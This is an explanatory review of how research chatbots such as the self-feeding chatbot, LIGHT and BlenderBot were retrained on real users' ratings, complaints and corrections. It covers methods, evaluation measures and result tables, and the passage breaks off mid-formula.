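# Learning from Real Users' Feedback in Deployed Open-Domain Chatbots

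## What it means for a chatbot to learn from its users

An open-domain chatbot is designed to converse on any topic rather than complete one fixed task, such as booking a table. Developers usually train one on a fixed collection of text and then stop training it, so nothing people later tell it affects how it answers the next person. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) and their collaborators instead had people talk to research chatbots, saved the conversations along with people's ratings and complaints, and retrained the chatbots on this data. The main attempts were the self-feeding chatbot in 2019, a fantasy role-playing game called LIGHT in 2020, and BlenderBot 3 in 2022. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022 and followed it with a retrained successor, BlenderBot 3x, in 2023.

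### How developers built these chatbots

Training came in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning trains that network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The first BlenderBot is typical. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pre-trained it to predict each of 1.5 billion Reddit comments from the thread above it. Reddit threads are group discussions and contain a lot of noise and abuse, so the team then fine-tuned it on four much smaller sets of two-way conversations by crowdworkers. Crowdworkers are paid per task, usually online, to converse with a model or judge its messages. In one of the four sets, ConvAI2, pairs of crowdworkers each received a few invented facts about themselves and had to get to know each other. A safety classifier flagged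 17.8% of one model's replies to Reddit threads before fine-tuning and 9.5% after it.

The chatbots also differed in how they produced replies. A retrieval model scores each reply in a ready-made store against the conversation so far and sends the highest-scoring one. The self-feeding chatbot in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) chose among 127,712 messages that crowdworkers had written to each other. Developers can vet such a store in advance, which is why the LIGHT team let only retrieval models talk to players, but the bot can never send a sentence that isn't in the store. A generative model, such as BlenderBot 3, writes its reply piece by piece, so it can respond to anything, but it can also invent facts or write something offensive.

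### Why researchers wanted conversations from use

People who are paid to hold conversations follow the instructions of whoever pays them. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that data from such conversations is unlikely to match what organic users want, that is, people who use a system by choice and without pay. Deployment data, the conversations and feedback collected while a model is in use, was first attractive because it matched real demand better.

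Conversations with users also expose the model's own mistakes. A person talking to the bot often reacts to an error immediately, whereas chats between two crowdworkers don't show what the bot gets wrong. Hancock and colleagues point out that a mistake is much easier to detect from a reply like "What are you talking about?" than from the bot's message alone.

Collecting dialogue from users can also be cheaper than crowdsourcing it. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020), dialogue from the LIGHT game cost one fifth as much per message as crowdsourced dialogue, and the money went on advertisements for the game. This saving covers only the conversations. Someone still has to judge which messages are good, and for BlenderBot 3x, Meta paid three crowdworkers per message to do this for a sample.

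### Three ways to learn from one exchange

In an invented example, a bot asks a user how her week was, and she answers, "Great, I just got back from hiking in Wales." The bot replies, "Do you have any pets?" She writes back, "That's random. You could have asked where I walked."

One option is to imitate the user. The developer treats her answer about Wales as a good reply to a question about someone's week and trains the bot to produce similar answers, using the bot's own messages only as context. LIGHT used this method on the assumption that an engaged person writes sensible replies even when the bot does not. But her second message would be a poor example, because a bot that copied it would tell people they were being random. The self-feeding chatbot therefore imitated only users who seemed content, which it judged with a satisfaction classifier, a model that predicts whether the user was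 content with the chatbot's last message.

A chatbot can also learn from verdicts on its turns, such as that "Do you have any pets?" was a bad reply at that point. Explicit feedback is a verdict the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs down or a chosen reason ("off topic"). Implicit feedback is evidence of quality in what the user does next, such as replying at length, showing annoyance or leaving. With enough human verdicts, developers can train a reward model, which scores new messages as good or bad. The scores can then steer fine-tuning towards good messages and away from bad ones. They also allow reranking, in which the system generates several candidate replies and sends the one that a scoring model rates highest. However, a thumbs down on the question about pets doesn't show what the bot should have said instead.

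When a user complains, "You could have asked where I walked," she tells the bot what it should have said, which is a reason to learn from the words themselves. A developer can turn her complaint into the reply the bot should have given and train the model on it directly, or leave the complaint as written and train the model to predict it.

Imitation is the simplest of these methods, but it depends on both parties doing the same job. In small talk, each side asks, answers and volunteers things, so a good human turn is also a good bot turn. Users' turns become less worth copying as people treat the chatbot more like an assistant. If a user types "Find me a recipe for lentil soup," a bot trained to imitate her would ask its users for recipes. The BlenderBot 3 report makes this objection, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023),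 the report on BlenderBot 3x, repeats it for people who issue instructions. Hancock and colleagues had already noted that in such a setting corrections stay usable but the usefulness of imitation becomes unclear.

### Predicting the teacher's reply

One way to improve a chatbot's answers is to train it to predict what the person will say back. The idea goes back to question answering. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) used very short stories (Mary went to the hallway, Mary travelled to the kitchen), each followed by a question (where is Mary?), a learner's answer, and a scripted reply from a teacher, such as "No, the answer is kitchen." The paper compared imitating all of the learner's answers, imitating only the rewarded ones, and a new method called forward prediction, in which the network learns to predict the teacher's reply.

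The network first gives every candidate answer $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being correct, without seeing which answer the learner chose. It then forms the sum

$$o = \sum_i p_i\,(y_i + \beta\,[i=a])$$

where $y_i$ is the vector that represents candidate $i$, $a$ is the answer the learner actually gave, the bracket equals 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, and $\beta$ is a learned marker. From $o$, together with its reading of the question and story, the network predicts the teacher's reply. The marker enters the sum with weight $p_a$, so there is a lot of $\beta$ when the network itself favours the learner's answer and very little when it does not. To predict "Yes, that's right!" in the right places, the network has to put its probability on the right answers. After training, one removes the extra layers and is left with an ordinary question-answering model.

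When the teacher gave no rewards but supplied the correct answer in words after every mistake, forward prediction answered 98% to 100% of test questions correctly, even if as few as 1% of the learner's answers in the training data had been right. Reward-based imitation stayed below 30% because it had no rewarded answers to imitate. Most of forward prediction's benefit came from the corrections. When the teacher replied only yes or no, its accuracy fell from 93% to 30% as the learner's answers in the training data got worse.

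Weston's teacher was a script with a handful of stock phrases. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, replaced it with crowdworkers, who wrote questions about films and commented in their own words on the model's answers. A model trained on 1,000 questions with known answers got 33.3% of test questions right. Adding written comments on 10,000 further answers, with no rewards, raised this to 43.1% when the team combined forward prediction with imitation of the known answers. However, the crowdworkers had the correct answers in front of them when they wrote their comments, which a chatbot's users generally do not.

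The same work found that forward prediction could fail once the model became accurate. In simulation, over six rounds of collecting replies and retraining, its accuracy was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. When the model was nearly always right, the teacher nearly always approved, so the next model learned to predict approval whatever the answer. Training equally on each kind of reply kept accuracy at 97% or above. A companion work, *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), studied bots that ask the teacher for help. The self-feeding chatbot combined asking with forward prediction in small talk, where a message may have many acceptable replies.

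### Measuring whether a chatbot improved

Four measures recur in this research. Three are automatic and compare the model with a reply that a human wrote. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, used all three to rank competing chatbots.

- Hits@1/20 is the share of cases in which the model picks the human's real reply out of 20 candidates, the other 19 being random messages. A model that finds the real reply in 9 cases out of 20 scores 45%, and blind guessing scores 5%.
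- Word-overlap F1 combines precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the human's reply) with recall (the share of the human's words that occur in the model's), as $2PR/(P+R)$. If the human wrote "i love walking my dog" and the model "i love my cat", precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67.
- Perplexity measures how well a generative model predicts the human's reply word by word: $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\log p(w_i)\right)$ over the $m$ words, each given the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten words each time. Lower is better and the minimum is 1.
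- The share of responses judged good is what it sounds like. If human judges accept 85 of 100 replies, the score is 85%.

The automatic measures are easy to compute and still in use, but none is reliable on its own. *PsyAgent* (2026) reports all three on ConvAI2. Dinan and colleagues found that a bot that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entrant in their competition on F1. Hugging Face won on all three automatic measures but lost the human evaluation to Lost in Conversation, scoring 2.68 to its rival's 3.11 on a four-point scale of enjoyment. Lost in Conversation had picked the real reply only 17.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for Hugging Face. Hugging Face's bot likely lost because it asked too many questions, a fault that measures of single replies can't detect. It opened a reply with a question word 107 times in 100 conversations, compared with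 12 times for humans.

Perplexity has a better record than F1 of predicting human ratings. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared versions of Google's chatbot Meena and found that perplexity closely tracked human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were ($R^2 = 0.93$). However, those were all versions of one model. Roller and colleagues showed that forcing a model to write longer replies, which doesn't change its perplexity, made judges prefer it by 83% to 17%.

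Human judgments are closer to what matters, but they are also noisy. Meena's crowdworkers agreed with each other 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66% of the time on whether it was specific. A percentage of good responses also means little unless the reader knows who judged them.

### Paid users, organic users and the word "deployment"

The same caution applies to who was talking to the chatbot. In Hancock and colleagues' work, "deployment" meant conversations with crowdworkers who were instructed to chat naturally. In LIGHT, the users were more than 13,000 unpaid players of a free game, and in the BlenderBot 3 reports they were members of the public on an open website. An improvement with crowdworkers is evidence that a learning method can work with cooperative partners, but not that it will work with people who are bored, joking or hostile.

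The ConvAI2 competition gave an early sign that the difference is large. Its organisers had the same chatbots talk to both crowdworkers and volunteers on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. The volunteers held fewer long, coherent conversations and tended to give lower ratings. Many of their dialogues were senseless or offensive, and one person typed "Bye" repeatedly and then rated the bot five out of five. The organisers had no systematic way to separate such conversations from the good ones, so they discarded the volunteers' results and used only the crowdworkers' to decide the winner. Projects that set out to learn from the public could not discard the public's conversations in this way.

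In this literature, "continual learning" means repeated rounds of collecting conversations, retraining on them and deploying the new model, although the phrase suggests a bot that changes as people talk to it. LIGHT went through three rounds. A footnote to the word "continually" in the BlenderBot 3 report's title explains that the model trains on successive large batches and does not update online. Batches are easier to manage with real people, and in simulations by Li and colleagues, batch size made little difference to the result. But users had to wait a long time for their feedback to improve the bot. The experiments behind BlenderBot 3x used conversations from August to November 2022, so a thumbs down in August could improve only a successor that Meta described in 2023.

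## The self-feeding chatbot, tested with paid conversation partners

The self-feeding chatbot, built by Hancock and colleagues, saves its partner's messages as examples to imitate while the partner seems content. When the partner seems unhappy, the bot asks what it should have said and saves the answer. Retraining on both kinds of example made the bot better at predicting what people say to each other in small talk. The team did not test whether retraining also made the bot better to talk to.

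### Three tasks and a threshold

The bot had to learn three tasks. In the dialogue task, it chose its next message based on the conversation so far. In the satisfaction task, it predicted whether the person was content with what it had just said, based on the conversation up to and including the person's latest message. In the feedback task, it predicted what the person would answer when it asked for a correction.

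Before deployment, the bot needs some human data for both dialogue and predicting satisfaction. For dialogue, the team took the crowdworker small talk from ConvAI2 and left out the invented facts about each speaker. This gave 131,438 human-human examples, each pairing a stretch of conversation with the message a person wrote next. For satisfaction, crowdworkers chatted with an early version of the bot and rated each of its messages from 1 to 5. The team counted a 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to keep the two classes apart. The classifier in the main experiments was trained on only 1,000 of these labelled turns.

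Once the bot is in use, the classifier gives every turn a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system saves the person's message as a new dialogue example and the bot continues the conversation. If it is below 0.5, the bot writes "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?", saves the answer as a feedback example, and asks the person for a new topic. It also clears its conversation history so that the complaint and the correction don't become context for its next message. The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and a higher one would make the bot ask for help more often and save fewer messages as dialogue examples. The developers periodically retrain the bot on the original data plus everything it has saved.

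The team removed the bot's mistake, the complaint and the request for help from each feedback example so that what remains looks like normal conversation, according to ParlAI's *Self-feeding Chatbot*, the page that accompanies the released data. The network therefore predicts what a person would suggest the bot say in place of the removed mistake, whereas in Weston's forward prediction it predicted the teacher's reaction to a particular answer.

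The network was small, with one or two layers, and ParlAI puts the training time at about ten minutes on one graphics processor. It turns the context $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ and each candidate message $c$ into a vector $g(c)$, and the candidate's score is the dot product of the two. Training minimises

$$-\lambda \log \frac{\exp\big(h(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big(h(x)\cdot g(c)\big)}$$

where $y$ is the message the person really wrote and the sum runs over $y$ and the correct messages for the other examples in the same training batch. The network therefore learns to pick the right message out of a crowd of wrong ones. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 for dialogue and between 0.5 and 1.5 for feedback. Both tasks share all of the network's parameters, which is how practice at predicting corrections can change the bot's replies. A special token marks the feedback messages so that the network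 can tell the two kinds apart. The satisfaction classifier is a separate network.

### One conversation through the loop

In one of the sample chats Hancock and colleagues published, a crowdworker asks the bot, "what's the last mistake you made?" The bot replies that it has a toothpick business. "that's not what i asked," the worker writes. The classifier scores this as dissatisfaction, and the bot asks what it could have said. The worker answers, "told me about a recent mistake." The bot's question in these chats is longer than the standard one and includes the words "whether i messed up or not", so it still makes sense if the classifier raised a false alarm.

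The system now has a feedback example. Its context is the question about mistakes, and its target is "told me about a recent mistake", exactly as typed. The method uses this text even though it isn't worded like a reply.

The bot does better on a new topic. When the worker asks what it does for a living, it says it is a psychology major and asks the same question back. The worker replies that they are also a student, studying law. The system classifies this reply as satisfied, so it saves the exchange as a dialogue example, with the bot's question in the context and the worker's answer as the target. Then the bot says, "oh, my five children and husband all speak spanish as well." The worker objects, and the bot asks for feedback again. The worker suggests that it could have "talked about your college courses", which the system saves as another feedback example.

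In the same chat, the classifier also misses a plain complaint. The worker asks how old the bot's children are, gets an answer about air conditioning, and writes, "that has nothing to do with what i said." The bot does not apologize, and the system, following its rule, stores the complaint as a message to imitate.

### How much the saved examples helped

The team started with a bot trained on 20,000 human-human examples and collected 40,000 feedback examples from 17,250 ten-turn conversations with crowdworkers. They retrained the bot on the first 20,000 and used the new version to collect the rest. The logs also supplied 60,000 human-bot examples, which were messages from satisfied workers for the bot to imitate. The team didn't filter out bad workers, though some misread the instructions or treated the bot as a question-answering service.

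The test was hits@1/20 on conversations between people. Each figure in the table is an average over 20 training runs.

| Added to the human-human examples | 20k human-human | 40k | 60k | 131k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| 60k imitated messages | 35.4% | 37.9% | 40.2% | 45.0% |
| 20k feedback | 35.0% | 38.9% | 41.1% | 45.4% |
| 60k feedback | 37.8% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
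| 60k imitated messages and 60k feedback | 39.7% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% |

The saved examples helped however much human-human data the chatbot started with, and using both kinds of example always beat using only one. The benefit fell from 9.4 points when that data was scarce to 1.6 points when it was plentiful.

Adding 120,000 examples that the bot gathered for itself to 20,000 human-human examples brought accuracy to 39.7%, while adding 40,000 more human-human examples instead would have brought it to 39.1%. By these figures from the table, it took roughly three self-gathered examples to replace one from a conversation between two people. That is worthwhile if users supply the examples for free. If a developer has to pay crowdworkers either way, as happened here, it's probably cheaper to have them talk to each other.

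On average, 20,000 feedback examples helped the chatbot about as much as 60,000 imitated messages. This is surprising, because in a sample of 200 feedback messages, only 53% could have been used word for word as replies. Another 24.5% added a phrase like "you could have said" to a possible reply, 14.5% were instructions ("answer the question about having children!") and 8% listed several options.

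Hancock and colleagues' explanation is that each piece of feedback addresses a mistake the bot made, whereas imitated messages come from moments when the conversation was already going well. The test itself may also have affected the result.

Feedback tends to repeat the topic of the user's question, even when it is useless as a reply, and recognising the topic helps a lot in picking one real message from among 19 random ones. Dinan and colleagues had found that most ranking models in ConvAI2 did worse when the candidates included the partner's last message, which suggests they relied heavily on shared words. Some of the gain from feedback may therefore come from better topic matching.

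Adding more imitated messages also stopped helping. With all 131,438 human-human examples in place, adding 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 imitated messages gave 45.5%, 45.1% and 45.0%. The team hoped that a deployed bot might gather a hundred times as much data as its developers had started with. These results give little reason to expect much from imitated messages on that scale, at least with a network this small.

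Fresh feedback was slightly better than old feedback. A model that learned from 40,000 examples collected all at once scored 36.7%. When half of the 40,000 came from conversations with the retrained bot, the score was 37.1%. The 0.4-point difference is statistically significant, and it makes sense because the newer complaints concern mistakes that the bot still makes. There was no such effect for imitated messages (35.4% against 35.3%). The right-hand column of the table may therefore understate the method a little, since those models had the full human-human data but learned from complaints about a much weaker bot.

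### A re-test with a stronger network

*Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback* (Sreedhar, Ni and Reddy, 2020) tested the feedback data on two networks. The first resembled the original and had 23 million parameters. Adding the feedback raised its accuracy from 49.49% to 49.97%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The second had 256 million parameters, and adding the feedback lowered its accuracy from 69.94% to 68.48%.

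So the raw feedback did not help a good model. Sreedhar and colleagues say only that they trained on the two kinds of data combined, so this condition may have lacked the special token that marked feedback in the original. A bigger network added 20 points on the same conversations, far more than the self-gathered examples ever did in 2019.

The problem seems to have been the form of the feedback more than its content. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a second model to rewrite each piece of feedback as a natural reply. A generator produced the rewrite, and a discriminator trained to tell feedback from ordinary conversation pushed it to drop phrases such as "you should have". To preserve the meaning, they also trained the generator to recover the original feedback from its own rewrite. For example, the model turned "tell me about your favorite show" into "I love watching TV shows and sitcoms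 like friends". With the rewritten feedback, the stronger network reached 75.96%, six points above where it started.

About a quarter of the rewrites in a sample of 200 were wrong. In one published example, a user asked for the Greek goddess of love and then suggested "venus", and the rewriting model turned this into a remark about an athlete who had played with Jürgen Klinsmann. Hand-written rules for stripping out the extra words did not work, leaving the stronger network at 68.83%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) applies a similar idea to recent language models. If a user complains that an answer lacked detail, a model generates a more detailed answer to the original message, which then becomes training data.

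### Detecting a mistake from the user's reply

The loop depends on detecting when to request feedback. Hancock and colleagues compared three ways of finding the bot's bad messages and scored each by F1, which balances precision (the share of flagged messages that were bad) against recall (the share of bad messages that the method flagged).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the top candidate | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
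| Small gap between the top two candidates | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Hand-written patterns | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Satisfaction classifier, 1,000 labels | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Satisfaction classifier, 40,000 labels | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The first two methods use the model's own uncertainty and were nearly useless. Their recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.38 are what flagging every message would give if 38% of them were bad. When the team required a precision of at least 0.5, both methods found only 4% of the mistakes. The hand-written patterns, which matched phrases such as "makes no sense", were usually right when they flagged a message but missed most complaints.

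Uncertainty is a poor signal of a bad reply in small talk, partly because many replies can be fine. If someone mentions seafood, a bot can reasonably say that it loves fish or that it hates fish, so it may be uncertain which to choose even when both are acceptable. A weak model's confidence is also unreliable, since the flaw that made it choose a bad message can make it confident in that message. The user's reaction adds new information from someone who understood the conversation. Most complaints express confusion or ask for clarification, so they are fairly similar, and a small classifier can learn to recognize them from a few examples.

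Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, found that seeing the user's next message helps human judges too. Four raters scored system messages from four sets of dialogues, first without the user's next message and then with it. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.36 to 0.62 for a bus information service, but only from 0.20 to 0.29 and from 0.17 to 0.35 for two sets of everyday conversation. Without the next message, the raters were also about twice as likely to overrate the system as to underrate it. Even with it, they often disagreed about how to score messages in open conversation.

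That makes an F1 of 0.84 look surprisingly high, and the bot's poor quality probably explains much of it. A bot that answers a question about children with a remark about air conditioning provokes obvious complaints. Leaving out the messages rated 2 also removed many borderline cases, which a deployed bot would still have to handle. Using forty times as many labels reduced false alarms but left recall at 0.84, perhaps because some unhappy workers wrote nothing that showed they were unhappy.

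A reaction that sounds negative can also follow a good reply. Hashimoto and Sassano (2018), in *Detecting Absurd Conversations from Intelligent Assistant Logs by Exploiting User Feedback Utterances*, had already searched an assistant's logs for reactions such as "what are you talking about?" They point out that "don't be silly!" may be a response to a joke that worked, so they used a second classifier to estimate how clearly each reaction signalled a bad reply. Their system could find bad conversations, but they did not use these to retrain the assistant.

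Detecting dissatisfaction is harder with fluent models. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, studied 824 messages to ChatGPT, 17.8% of which followed a response that the user had personally marked as dissatisfying. They measured average precision across all possible thresholds, on which random guessing would score 17.8%. A small model that read only the user's message scored 33.1%, and GPT-5.1, given instructions but no examples, scored 25.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with an F1 score, and the small model had only about 500 messages to learn from. A detector that looked for confusion would have missed messages such as "SHORTER", which one dissatisfied user wrote after receiving a draft Instagram bio, and "5 more", which another wrote after asking for ten more unusual uses for a brick and getting them.

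### Why the bot could not learn from its own replies

Hancock and colleagues also tried training the bot on its own messages, which made it much worse. With 20,000 human-human examples, adding 33,000 of the bot's messages cut accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they used the classifier to screen out bad messages, keeping only those it scored above 0.5, accuracy still fell to 22.7%. With the full human-human data, adding the filtered messages cut accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%.

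The bot could only choose these messages from a store of sentences that people had written. Its errors were in matching messages to context, and training on its choices taught the network to repeat those errors.

To filter more strictly, the team then trained a classifier on more than 34,000 labelled examples to recognise only messages with the top rating of 5. Even when it had to find only a tenth of these messages, no more than 70% of those it picked were actually rated 5. People respond to bad messages with a few kinds of complaint, but after a good message the conversation can continue in countless ways. To judge whether such a conversation makes sense, a classifier must be able to recognise a fitting reply, which is what the bot was trying to learn. BlenderBot 3x, however, was later trained on filtered bot replies.

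Classifier mistakes had a much milder effect on the imitated messages, where a misplaced complaint is still something a person said in that context. When the team stopped filtering out complaints, accuracy fell by 1.2 points with 20,000 human-human examples and by 0.6 points with the full set.

### What the accuracy test left out

Hits@1/20 had already proved a weak guide to human judgments in ConvAI2. One reason, as Dinan and colleagues pointed out, is that the model only has to predict the next message in a conversation between two people, so it never has to continue from something it said itself. This is a serious gap when testing a method meant to repair a bot's mistakes, because the test conversations contained none.

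A second test still measured prediction, but it came a little closer to real use by raising the number of candidates from 20 to 10,000. The self-gathered examples still helped, raising the score from 0.8% to 2.0% with 20,000 human-human examples and from 2.5% to 2.8% with the full set. These low scores partly understate the model's ability, since many of the 10,000 messages might have been acceptable replies.

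None of the paper's ten appendices compares the original and retrained bots in live conversation. Eskenazi and colleagues noted at the time that the improvement was on an offline test. The team already had a way to run a live test, because its crowdworkers had rated the early bot message by message. Collecting the same ratings for the retrained bot would have shown directly whether people found its messages better.

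The use of crowdworkers matters most for the feedback, because they were paid to do the task and kept answering the bot's questions however often it asked. Eskenazi and colleagues argue that paid workers want to finish a task and will tolerate failures that a person with a real need would not. In one of their examples, a paid user asks for Eritrean food, then says yes when the system asks to confirm that any kind of food will do.

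In a typical ten-turn conversation, the self-feeding chatbot would have asked an organic user for help more than twice, and each time it would then have dropped the subject and asked for a new one. The experiment could not measure how many of these users would have explained the bot's mistakes and how many would have left. Shuster and colleagues, who turned to unpaid players the following year, described the self-feeding study as working with "more limited data from paid crowdworkers". Later experiments with paid workers kept free-form feedback as a training target and compared it with other kinds of feedback.

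## Which kinds of feedback help most: controlled comparisons with paid workers

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), a Meta study, collected several kinds of feedback on the same conversations and retrained two chatbots on each kind. Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained chatbots, a live test that the self-feeding chatbot never had. Every kind of feedback raised the share of messages that the workers accepted. Feedback on the component that had failed, such as the search query, helped most, and adding good-or-bad ratings to it helped further.

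### How the workers gave feedback

The team first asked 152 crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. Each worker named a topic, three tasks related to it, and how they would judge whether the bot had completed them. This produced 1,108 tasks. One worker wanted to hear about small hypoallergenic dogs, and another wanted help choosing gravel for a driveway.

Crowdworkers then picked one of two randomly chosen tasks and asked a bot for help over several messages. They judged every bot message. If a message was bad, they described the problem in their own words and picked a cause. When the bot had searched for the wrong thing, the worker wrote a better query. When it had overlooked something in the search results, the worker selected the relevant passage. For any other problem, the worker wrote the reply the bot should have given.

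The system then repaired the conversation by making the bot use the worker's query on its next turn or giving it the selected passage to read. If the worker had written a whole reply, the system sent that in place of the bot's. Without these repairs, a weak bot could have got stuck on its first mistake, and the team would have learned nothing about the later stages of a task. Panels of three crowdworkers judged 90.4% of the tasks successful, but much of that success came from the repairs.

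The resulting dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), has more than 14,000 conversations and 210,000 messages, about half of them from bots. The training set from the first round contains 38,523 bot messages. Workers rejected 18,655 of these and wrote a full replacement for 6,601.

### Turning feedback into training

Both chatbots have about 3 billion parameters and can search the internet. BlenderBot 2 reads several search results together and writes its reply in one step. SeeKeR first writes out a relevant piece of information from the results and then bases its reply on that.

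Corrected replies are the easiest feedback to use, because developers can fine-tune the bot on them directly. Xu and colleagues could also fine-tune on bot replies that workers had approved. The self-feeding chatbot got worse when it trained on its own messages, but a classifier, not workers, had selected those messages.

For component-level training, the team used the corrected queries and selected passages as well as the corrected replies. They used the queries to train the network that writes search queries, and the passages to train the step in which SeeKeR picks out information. BlenderBot 2 has no such step, so they trained it to produce the passage as a separate task, marked with special tokens. They handled written complaints the same way, as the self-feeding chatbot's developers had done.

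The team trained a reward model with 311 million parameters on the verdicts and used it for reranking. They also tried "reward-based learning", in which the bot writes several candidate replies for each training conversation, the reward model picks the best, and the team fine-tunes the bot on that reply. Neither method can help much if all the candidates are bad.

### How DIRECTOR uses verdicts while writing

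Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, proposed applying the verdicts earlier, while the bot is still composing its reply. The final layer of a generative model, the language-model head, gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. DIRECTOR adds a second final layer, the classifier head, which estimates how likely the message is to be a good one if it continues with that token. Good replies can train both heads, but bad replies train only the classifier head. To choose the next token $x_t$, the system combines the two:

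$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{good}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

Here $Z$ rescales the results so they add up to 1, and $\gamma$ controls the classifier's weight. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 recovers the ordinary language model.

Suppose a bot is explaining the Wars of the Roses and has written "The Yorkists fought the". In this invented example, it considers three words:

| Next word | Language-model head | Classifier head | Combined, γ = 1 | Combined, γ = 0.35 |
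|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60 | 0.20 | 27% | 48% |
| Lancastrians | 0.30 | 0.90 | 61% | 41% |
| Scots | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11% | 11% |

With $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum of 0.44 gives the percentages. The classifier outweighs the language model, so the right word becomes the most likely. With $\gamma = 0.35$, the wrong word is still slightly more likely. The commands Xu and colleagues released with their models use 1 for SeeKeR and 0.35 for BlenderBot 2.

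Earlier systems also steered a model word by word, but they ran a separate classifier on each candidate word, which made them 8 to 40 times slower than the unmodified model. DIRECTOR's two heads share the rest of the network and score all the words at once, so it runs at nearly normal speed. Arora and colleagues first tested it on toxic prompts. Human judges rated 107 of its 150 replies safe, compared with 54 for the unmodified model, though some of the safe replies were less relevant to the prompt.

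### What the crowdworkers preferred

In the table, "good" is the share of bot messages that crowdworkers accepted while talking to the bot, and the rating is their score out of 5 for the whole conversation.

| Feedback used for retraining | BlenderBot 2: good | Rating | SeeKeR: good | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Verdicts, reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
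| Verdicts, reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 | – | – |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Verdicts, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Component-level corrections | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Component-level corrections and verdicts, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

Component-level feedback was the best single kind for both bots, beating corrected replies alone by 1.7 points for BlenderBot 2 and 4.5 for SeeKeR. Some of this lead may come from having more data, because component-level feedback included the 6,601 corrected replies and added about 12,000 corrected queries and selected passages, nearly tripling the number of corrections.

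The workers' reasons for rejecting messages are better evidence that the kind of feedback matters. After component-level training, workers blamed the search query for 8.4% of BlenderBot 2's messages, down from 12.1%, but blamed its use of the search results for 20.8%, up from 18.6%. For SeeKeR, both figures fell, from 11.9% to 8.6% for the search query and from 12.5% to 10.5% for the use of results. One would expect this difference if a selected passage mainly helps a bot that has a separate step for choosing passages.

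The rest of the ranking depends on the bot. Corrected replies helped BlenderBot 2 more than verdicts used with DIRECTOR, but the order was reversed for SeeKeR. Perhaps SeeKeR could already write decent replies and mostly needed help avoiding bad ones. Written complaints helped SeeKeR least. They contain more information than verdicts, but learning to predict complaints is an indirect way of learning to avoid them. Sreedhar and colleagues had found the same problem with the self-feeding chatbot's data.

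The case for verdicts is less clear when judged by ratings of whole conversations. Reward-based learning raised BlenderBot 2's share of good messages by about 3 percentage points but lowered its rating from 3.09 to 2.83. When both bots learned from verdicts alone through DIRECTOR, workers accepted more of their messages but rated the conversations slightly lower. A bot can presumably learn to avoid statements people object to without getting much better at the task they wanted help with. The ratings are imprecise, though, because workers had been repairing the conversations as they went.

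The choice of chatbot mattered more than any of the feedback. SeeKeR without any feedback (49.3%) did better than BlenderBot 2 with the best combination of feedback (47.0%). The original BlenderBot, which cannot search the internet, scored 24.8%.

Xu and colleagues also held out 114 tasks to test whether the bots had improved at things nobody had given feedback on. The ranking mostly did not hold on these tasks when measured by word-overlap F1. Component-level training raised BlenderBot 2's score from 15.3 to 15.4. Adding verdicts through DIRECTOR gave 16.0, but verdicts with DIRECTOR alone gave 17.6. SeeKeR went from 20.8 to 20.9 with the best combination. F1 is a crude measure, so these results don't overturn the human verdicts, but they only weakly support the idea that the bots had learned skills that carry over to new requests.

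DIRECTOR did not stay ahead for long, at least on F1. Later in 2022, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, trained BlenderBot 2 on the same verdicts with a method that needs no second head. For each token of a bad reply, the method samples an alternative from the tokens that the model itself currently ranks highest. It then adds the penalty

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

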